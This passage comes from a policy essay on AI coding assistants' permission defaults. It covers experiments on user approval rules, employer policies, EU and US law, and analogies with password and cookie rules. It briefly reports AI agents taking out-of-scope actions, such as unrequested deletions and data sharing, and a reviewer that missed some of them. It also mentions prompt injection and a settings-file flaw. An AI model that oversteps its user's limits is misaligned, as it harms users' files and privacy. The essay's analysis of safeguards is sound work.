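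It is less clear why this group then approved so many of the actions. Anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see a prompt, so the 67% leaves out some of the strictest people. That can't fully explain the result, because 60% of the overreaching actions still ran when those the rules decided automatically are included, compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already been careful. Yan didn't test this, and found no reliable difference in how much control the groups felt they had.

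The experiment was also limited because it lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's own money or messages at risk. Yan added people to the third group after the initial random assignment, but the original participants showed a similar gap. Four broad categories may also be too few, and people might commit more readily to a rule about one recipient or a maximum price.

Yan's automated review also differed from Claude Code's auto mode in that it sent the actions it flagged to the participant instead of blocking them. It flagged all seven overreaching actions, so blocking would have stopped them all, but participants often approved them. The experiment is therefore better evidence against handing difficult decisions back to users than against automated review.

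### Making rules easier to write

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. They found that designers mostly pursued three goals: low effort for the user, formal rules (precise enough to be unambiguous) and predictable enforcement (which doesn't depend on a model's judgment). No system fully achieved all three. Of the twelve that aimed for low effort, five also had predictable enforcement and two had formal rules, but none had both.

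These goals are hard to combine because rules are easiest to state in ordinary language, which the system then has to interpret. Yan built a prototype in which a model sorted an assistant's tools into categories so that users' rules could apply to them. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Michael and Roesner still think a system could achieve all three goals, since existing ones already combine two. They also found that only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

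Wu, Yang and colleagues tried to remove the effort of setting permissions by predicting people's choices. Their system uses a person's earlier answers and those of similar people to decide whether an assistant may share a piece of data. It matched the person's own choice 85.1% of the time, but always allowing sharing would have matched 69% of the time. Without earlier answers from the person, the system matched 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always allowing sharing.

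Wrongly sharing data also matters more than wrongly withholding it, and the system would have shared the data in 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. When it made only high-confidence decisions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about three-quarters of the requests to the user.

The test also left out the requests people were least sure about. It used only the answers "always share" and "never share", which participants gave to about 45% of requests, and dropped every answer that included "ask me next time". Yan's participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, so many real decisions may be of a kind the system was not tested on.

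Even a system that predicted people's choices perfectly would copy their mistakes. When the assistant requested data it didn't need and participants wrongly believed it did, they shared the data 78% of the time. A system that learned from those choices would overshare on their behalf without giving them another chance to notice.

### What an employer can enforce

Administrators can choose Claude Code settings that override employees' own. They can send these settings from a web console, through the software that manages the company's computers, or as a file on each machine. A sample policy from Anthropic blocks access to two files, turns off bypass mode, and makes Claude Code ignore permission rules that employees have written.

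Ignoring employees' rules matters because, according to Anthropic, employees can by default add to the list of allowed commands, though they can't remove anything from the company's list of forbidden ones. A company that forbids only the usual delete command may still have staff who let every Python script run, including ones that delete files, at least outside auto mode. Forbidding Claude's web tool also achieves little if Claude can reach the same sites with a shell command. An employer can prevent that by requiring the sandbox and listing the addresses that commands inside it may reach.

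Nuro and Garner Health have each combined firm rules, such as Nuro's ban on recursive deletes, with settings that users or teams choose for themselves. Vorwerck reports that Nuro's Kai Zhou uses auto mode for all his own code but goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's. Garner Health used to maintain lists of approved commands by hand. It has since made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and teams that work on its core intellectual property have made auto mode's reviewer stricter or looser to suit their work. Vorwerck doesn't say how many accidents either company had before or after these changes, so the cases don't show how much harm adapting the settings prevents.

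Central control also has gaps that an administrator could easily miss. Claude Cowork never fetches the policy from the web console, even when an employee signs in with a company account. When it runs on the employee's computer, it normally reads a policy stored there, but remote Cowork sessions have no such policy to read. If a company sends one policy from the console and puts another on each machine, Claude Code by default applies the console policy and ignores most of the other without a warning. Auto mode is now the usual default on every plan, so an employer that wants people to approve actions has to change the setting.

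OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards "less governed alternatives". For example, an employee might switch to a personal account, where the company's policy may not apply.

### Individuals and small firms

OpenAI's guide ends with a checklist for heads of security. It tells them to keep an inventory of their agents, rank them by the damage they could do, test them with malicious instructions, and make sure someone can stop them. A large company can give this work to a security team, but a freelance designer or a shop with five employees has nobody to do it.

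A small firm can still use some of the same tools. The web console comes with Anthropic's Team plan, and anyone with administrator rights can put a policy file on a computer. Individuals can turn off bypass mode in their own settings, as Anthropic explains, but they can turn it back on halfway through a tedious job. An employer's rule is harder to abandon because an employee who finds it annoying usually can't remove it.

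The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides responsibility for securing AI agents among several groups. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers build the models and defend them against prompt injection. Deployers, who serve agents to users, can provide sandboxes, limit access and monitor for unusual behaviour. Users decide what to use an agent for and how much access to give it. The Forum also wants tool makers and the operators of websites that agents visit to help.

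When someone subscribes to Claude Code directly, Anthropic both develops the model and serves the agent. Under the Forum's division of responsibilities, Anthropic should then provide the sandbox, though the Forum doesn't say so. OpenAI's advice to businesses also supports this conclusion. OpenAI tells them never to rely on a reviewing model alone to prevent actions that must not happen automatically, but an individual who accepts Claude Code's default without setting up the sandbox has little other protection.

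Providers already have much of what they would need to set permissions for individuals and small firms, as an employer does for its staff. Anthropic publishes a sample policy for organisations with its HIPAA configuration that includes a sandbox, a list of permitted web addresses and protection for passwords and keys. OpenAI has written similar rules for its own staff, including a list of common harmless commands that run without approval. A provider could turn settings like these into a ready-made profile for individuals and small firms, and let them grant access to one folder or web address at a time.

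## Leaving permissions to regulators and courts

Neither the EU nor the US Congress has passed a law specifying which tool calls an AI assistant may run without asking. From December 2027 the EU will require installed software to have secure defaults, but companies will mostly have to work out for themselves what that means. Most US AI bills concern how dangerous a model is before its release, and the few that deal with an assistant's everyday actions are still drafts or in committee.

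### Three ways to change a default

In the clean-up example, a law could protect last year's photographs by requiring every coding assistant to come with its sandbox on, or to show a permission prompt before it deletes anything. An inspector could check this in minutes by installing the product. The provider would comply by changing the setting, whether or not that made anyone safer.

A law could instead require a result, such as stopping 95% of unrequested deletions in an approved test, or letting users recover anything for 30 days after the assistant deletes it. The provider could then use prompts, a reviewing model, a sandbox or an undo function, and switch methods when a better one came along, but the inspector would need a good test to check the result.

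If the photographs disappear, their owner can claim compensation. Liability therefore gives a provider that expects such claims a reason to prevent the losses, although it sets no requirement in advance. A safeguard can be worth its cost even if the provider expects to pay for only a small share of the losses.

### What European law covers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to regulating the default itself. It applies to "products with digital elements", which include software that people install. These products must have a "secure by default configuration" and a way to return to it, if the maker's own risk assessment shows that the requirement is relevant. This duty starts on 11 December 2027. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

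The Act appears to cover Claude Code and Codex, because people install them, along with the remote computing they need to work. It probably doesn't cover an assistant that people use only through a website. That would leave out ChatGPT's agent mode for many users, even though that mode had the loosest permissions of the products Michael and Roesner tested.

The Act doesn't specify whether a secure configuration for a coding assistant includes a sandbox. Anthropic could argue that auto mode is secure enough, and a regulator could reply that a sandbox gives no protection unless users turn it on. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that may help settle such arguments, but the makers of most products will assess their own compliance. The Act is also about cybersecurity, so it fits prompt injection better than an assistant's mistake about which files are old.

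One part of the Act, in force since 11 September 2026, requires makers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Anthropic would now have to report the flaw that let a project's settings file run code before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the project, if attackers were exploiting it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, so it doesn't cover an assistant that tidies a project folder. It requires designers of high-risk systems to make sure that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. It also says overseers should be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and safety components of certain regulated products. If an employer set up an assistant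 to rank job applicants, the Article could apply to that system, and the employer might take on the duties of its provider.

Article 14 was originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, and the EU has moved to postpone this to 2 December 2027. The delay makes little difference to the tool permissions of an ordinary consumer assistant, because Article 14 wouldn't cover them on either date.

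The new Product Liability Directive does cover consumer assistants, because it treats software as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud. People harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The directive covers the destruction of data that its owner didn't use professionally, so someone who lost family photographs could claim compensation. A company that lost its customer database couldn't, and a freelance developer who lost a client's project probably couldn't either. Someone whose stolen password led only to a financial loss would also have to rely on other law. A provider can't use a contract to limit its liability for claims that qualify, so the cap in Anthropic's consumer terms wouldn't apply.

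The owner of the photographs would still have to show that the assistant was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and no court has yet decided how much safety that is when a user tells an assistant to "clean up the old files". Courts can order a provider to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect if the provider refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help people who sue as well as regulators.

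The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to bring claims based on a company's fault, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that incidents involving AI agents have renewed calls for a law of this kind. One difficulty is how to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and deploy a system.

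### American standards and bills

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on agent security, but its standards are generally voluntary for private companies. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative on standards for them. This work could eventually give courts and regulators a description of good practice, but for now it doesn't require Anthropic or OpenAI to change any settings.

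The Trump administration has mostly favoured existing liability law over new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports making developers pay for unsafe products. In October the administration's AI task force told companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences. It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

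Members of Congress have proposed safety rules and new grounds for suing. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft from Representative Lori Trahan that would help third parties sue developers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports on a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy about hacking by AI agents. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would set product-liability standards for AI. None of these proposals is law.

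| Bill | Stage | Main instrument | Would it reach tool permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government safety standards, and liability to third parties | Indirectly, when an assistant harms an outsider |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Approval before an advanced model's release | Not directly |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised since July | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Not directly |
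| AI AGENT Act | In committee | Duties for agents that act for consumers on large platforms | Yes, for online accounts but not local files |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Draft | Easier lawsuits by third parties | Indirectly |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced | Civil and criminal liability for hacking | Only when an agent hacks someone |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025 | Liability of developers and deployers to businesses and consumers | Indirectly, including for users' own losses |

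Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three frontier-model bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, allow the Commerce Secretary to block a dangerous model, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the Act would let states adopt stronger protections, and the sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text in November.

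The liability clause would matter if an assistant deleted a stranger's files or broke into another company's computers. It doesn't seem to cover a user's own photographs, since the user isn't a third party. The bill would also let officials require "meaningful human oversight", but that power is aimed at AI research inside the companies, not at what Claude does in a customer's folder. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months.

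### The bill that is about agents

The AI AGENT Act deals much more directly with permissions. Senator Mark Warner introduced it in July 2026 mainly to let people send their own agents to shops, social networks and other large online services. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) sees independent agents as a possible counterweight to the platforms' power, and the draft as an attempt to encourage such agents.

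The June 2026 draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, from Sen. Mark Warner's office, defines an AI agent as one with limited authority that the user has expressly granted and can withdraw. The agent must not go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, or cause the user foreseeable harm. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep a record of its actions for the user. Providers must take reasonable steps to make sure their agents comply, and they are responsible for a pattern of violations.

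These duties specify what an agent has to achieve, but not how. If someone asked an assistant to clear out old emails and it deleted their tax records, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could ask whether a prudent person would have done the same, without having to ask whether the provider had used a prompt or a reviewing model. Under the draft, each affected user counts as a separate violation when the FTC sets a fine. Breaking an FTC rule can cost over $50,000 per violation, so a faulty default that affected 1,000 people could in principle cost a provider more than $50 million.

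The draft covers only services with more than 50 million US customers, so it would not protect files on the user's own computer. It could apply when ChatGPT acts through a connected email account. It fits Claude in Chrome less well because, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. Under the draft, agents would use a separate interface that platforms provide for them.

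The bill also doesn't specify who pays when an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction or follows an injected one. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than they expected. The FTC might eventually punish the provider, but the customer, the hotel and the provider would still have to resolve who covers the charge.

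### Default passwords

Laws on default passwords are an example of rules that dictate a setting. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, largely by trying a list of about 60 factory usernames and passwords. Buyers had little reason to care, because an infected camera usually kept working while it helped attack someone else.

California's law, which took effect in January 2020, requires connected devices to have reasonable security features. A device that people can log in to from outside their local network can meet this requirement with a unique password or by making the user create a new login before first use. The UK began with a voluntary code in 2018, whose first guideline was to stop using default passwords, and made that guideline binding from April 2024. The UK rules also forbid obvious workarounds, such as giving devices sequential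 passwords. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

The ban on shared passwords set the same clear requirement for every manufacturer. An inspector needs only a couple of devices and their packaging to catch a violation. A unique password also costs little and rarely interferes with what the buyer wants to do.

There is better evidence of what companies changed than of whether the bans reduced attacks. The bans cover new devices, while old ones stay in use for years, and malware can also get in through software flaws. The best measurement concerns another duty in the same UK law, which requires manufacturers to publish a way to report security flaws. In surveys by the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, the share of manufacturers worldwide that did so rose from about one in ten in 2018 to roughly a third in 2024. Much of that rise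 came before the law took effect, and many of the manufacturers may not sell in the UK.

A few rules for AI assistants could be fairly simple. An inspector can check whether a fresh installation has bypass mode off, or whether it blocks shell commands from using the network. But a rule requiring "sandbox on" would need to define the term carefully. Otherwise, a provider could comply with a sandbox like Claude Code's in May, which by default let commands run unprotected if the sandbox couldn't start.

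### Cookie banners

European law has required websites to get consent for most non-essential cookies since a 2009 amendment to the ePrivacy Directive. Cookies are small files that, among other things, let advertisers follow people from site to site. The General Data Protection Regulation later raised the standard for valid consent, and in 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent.

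Websites responded with banners designed to get people to agree. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined consent pop-ups on popular UK websites and found that, by their reading of the law, only 11.8% met the minimum requirements. In their experiment with 40 people, moving the "reject" button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

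In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They concluded that fewer than 0.1% of people would agree to third-party cookies if websites left every option off by default.

If a button's position changes so many answers, a click on "accept" is weak evidence of what someone wants. Neither experiment followed people long enough to show whether a habit formed, but both results are what we would expect if visitors mostly wanted the banner to go away. In November 2025 the Commission itself proposed cutting the number of banners and letting people save their choice in the browser.

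If a law required an assistant to get consent before every deletion, the provider would have to show a permission prompt but would have a commercial reason to make saying yes easy. Such a law could also make prompts more common just as both main coding assistants have found ways to show fewer.

Cookie law is an awkward precedent, though, for people who want the law to specify results rather than methods. It required informed, freely given consent and let websites choose how to get it, without requiring a banner. The problem was that regulators could see the clicks but not whether anyone had understood the question.

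### Binding every competitor

One argument for regulation is that providers don't bear some of the losses from unsafe tool use. A fine or a legal requirement can make a safeguard worth its cost to them even when no customer asks for it.

A law also applies to all competitors at the same time. If Anthropic turned on Claude Code's sandbox and its rivals didn't do the same, some customers might leave when Docker stopped working. If every coding assistant were required to have a sandbox, those customers couldn't switch to a more convenient one, and makers of other tools would have a stronger reason to support sandboxes. The law would also give a minimum level of protection to buyers who can't tell a safe assistant from a dangerous one.

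The main objection is that lawmakers may choose a poor method and leave it in place for years. If a legislature had written the most cautious common practice into law in mid-2025, it would probably have required a prompt before every file write and shell command, a method that did badly in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Providers would then have had to get the law changed before they could replace those prompts with something better.

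Regulation can take a long time. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and its main duties start more than five years later. A detailed rule on reviewing models would almost certainly describe old products by the time it took effect, while a ban on shared passwords can stay useful for decades.

### Measuring results

Supporters of result-based standards can answer that a law could set a maximum miss rate without mentioning prompts, and let providers compete to meet it cheaply.

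That requires a reliable estimate of the miss rate. Anthropic's reviewer missed nine of the 52 real out-of-scope actions in its test set, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If the law allowed 20%, this test could not show whether the reviewer complied. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 1%, a provider would need about 300 representative cases without a miss.

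Synthetic cases are easier to collect, but the result depends on which ones the tester chooses. Claude Code's reviewer did far better on clearly dangerous commands than on limits the user hadn't stated, so it could pass or fail the same legal standard depending on the mix of cases. Providers could tune their reviewers to the test if the regulator published it, and would find it harder to challenge if it were secret. The standard would also need a limit on false blocks.

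Some results are easier to check because a computer can verify them without knowing what the user wanted. An inspector can run the clean-up command and check whether the deleted files can be restored. The inspector can also plant a fake password, have the assistant run a program that tries to send it away, and see whether it arrives. These tests let providers choose their method and don't require a count of real accidents. But they can't show whether the user wanted to send an email, so they would suit local files and network access better than actions on outside accounts.

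Independent auditors could do some of the testing. *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, discusses giving companies immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure. Under the AI AGENT draft, certification would create only a presumption that the provider had complied, which the FTC could overturn with evidence. This weaker protection seems safer while the tests are this poor, because full immunity would remove the provider's reason to fix a danger that the auditor had missed.

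### Proving who is to blame

Courts can assign liability without an agreed miss rate, and they can look at what happened in each case, including what the user asked for and which setting was on. But there are few precedents for damage by AI agents, and an agent's actions depend partly on the user's instructions. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it "remains unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible" for preventing their models from contributing to harm.

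Someone who lost photographs would have to find out why the assistant deleted them. The provider holds much of the evidence, and the same prompt may not produce the same command again. After an injection attack, the log may show only a request that looked authorised. The EU's disclosure rules help with this, and so would the records in the AI AGENT draft. But even with good records, it makes no sense to pay a lawyer to recover $300.

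Liability can work even when most people never claim. In the earlier worked example, the provider needed to bear about 2.2% of the losses. If one in ten people with a loss claimed, and three in ten of them won full compensation, the provider would bear 3%, which is enough. If only one in twenty claimed, it would bear 1.5%, and liability alone would not lead it to do the review.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written a model bill that would make claims easier by allowing class actions and banning forced arbitration. It would also void contracts that make other people cover a frontier developer's costs, as Anthropic's consumer terms do for claims by third parties. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, but the bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it wouldn't help with lost files.

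Liability could also bring back the prompts that its supporters hope to avoid. When a court asks whether a provider was careful, a record of the user clicking "approve" is useful evidence for the defence. A provider worried about lawsuits might show a prompt before every deletion, even if it knew that people didn't read the prompts. The record could also help the provider under the EU's directive, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, because a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

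The duties in the AI AGENT draft survive "any form of user consent", so a provider couldn't escape them just by getting the user to click. A court or regulator would still need to distinguish a click that waives protection from one that tells the agent what the user wants. If someone reads a clear warning and chooses to delete the photographs anyway, the agent has followed its instructions.

### Who would insure it

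Insurance could turn uncertain future claims into a cost that a provider pays now. An insurer might charge less for an assistant with a sandbox and an undo function, much as it might for a building with sprinklers. The provider would then have a reason to add them before any accident. But if the insurer charges every provider the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive, because it covers a careless provider's claims without charging that provider more.

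To set different premiums, insurers need to know how often each kind of default setting leads to a loss, and nobody has reliable figures for that. They also have to worry about many customers losing files at once. Suppose an assistant has a million users, and each has a separate one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 in a year. The insurer would pay close to $10 million every year. Now suppose instead that each year there is a 10% chance of a bad update that costs 1% of users $10,000 each. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in a bad one.

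Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A large provider can pay most claims itself, so a bad default would still cost it money. A small, uninsured provider could go bankrupt after a single bad update, leaving nobody to pay the compensation its users were owed.
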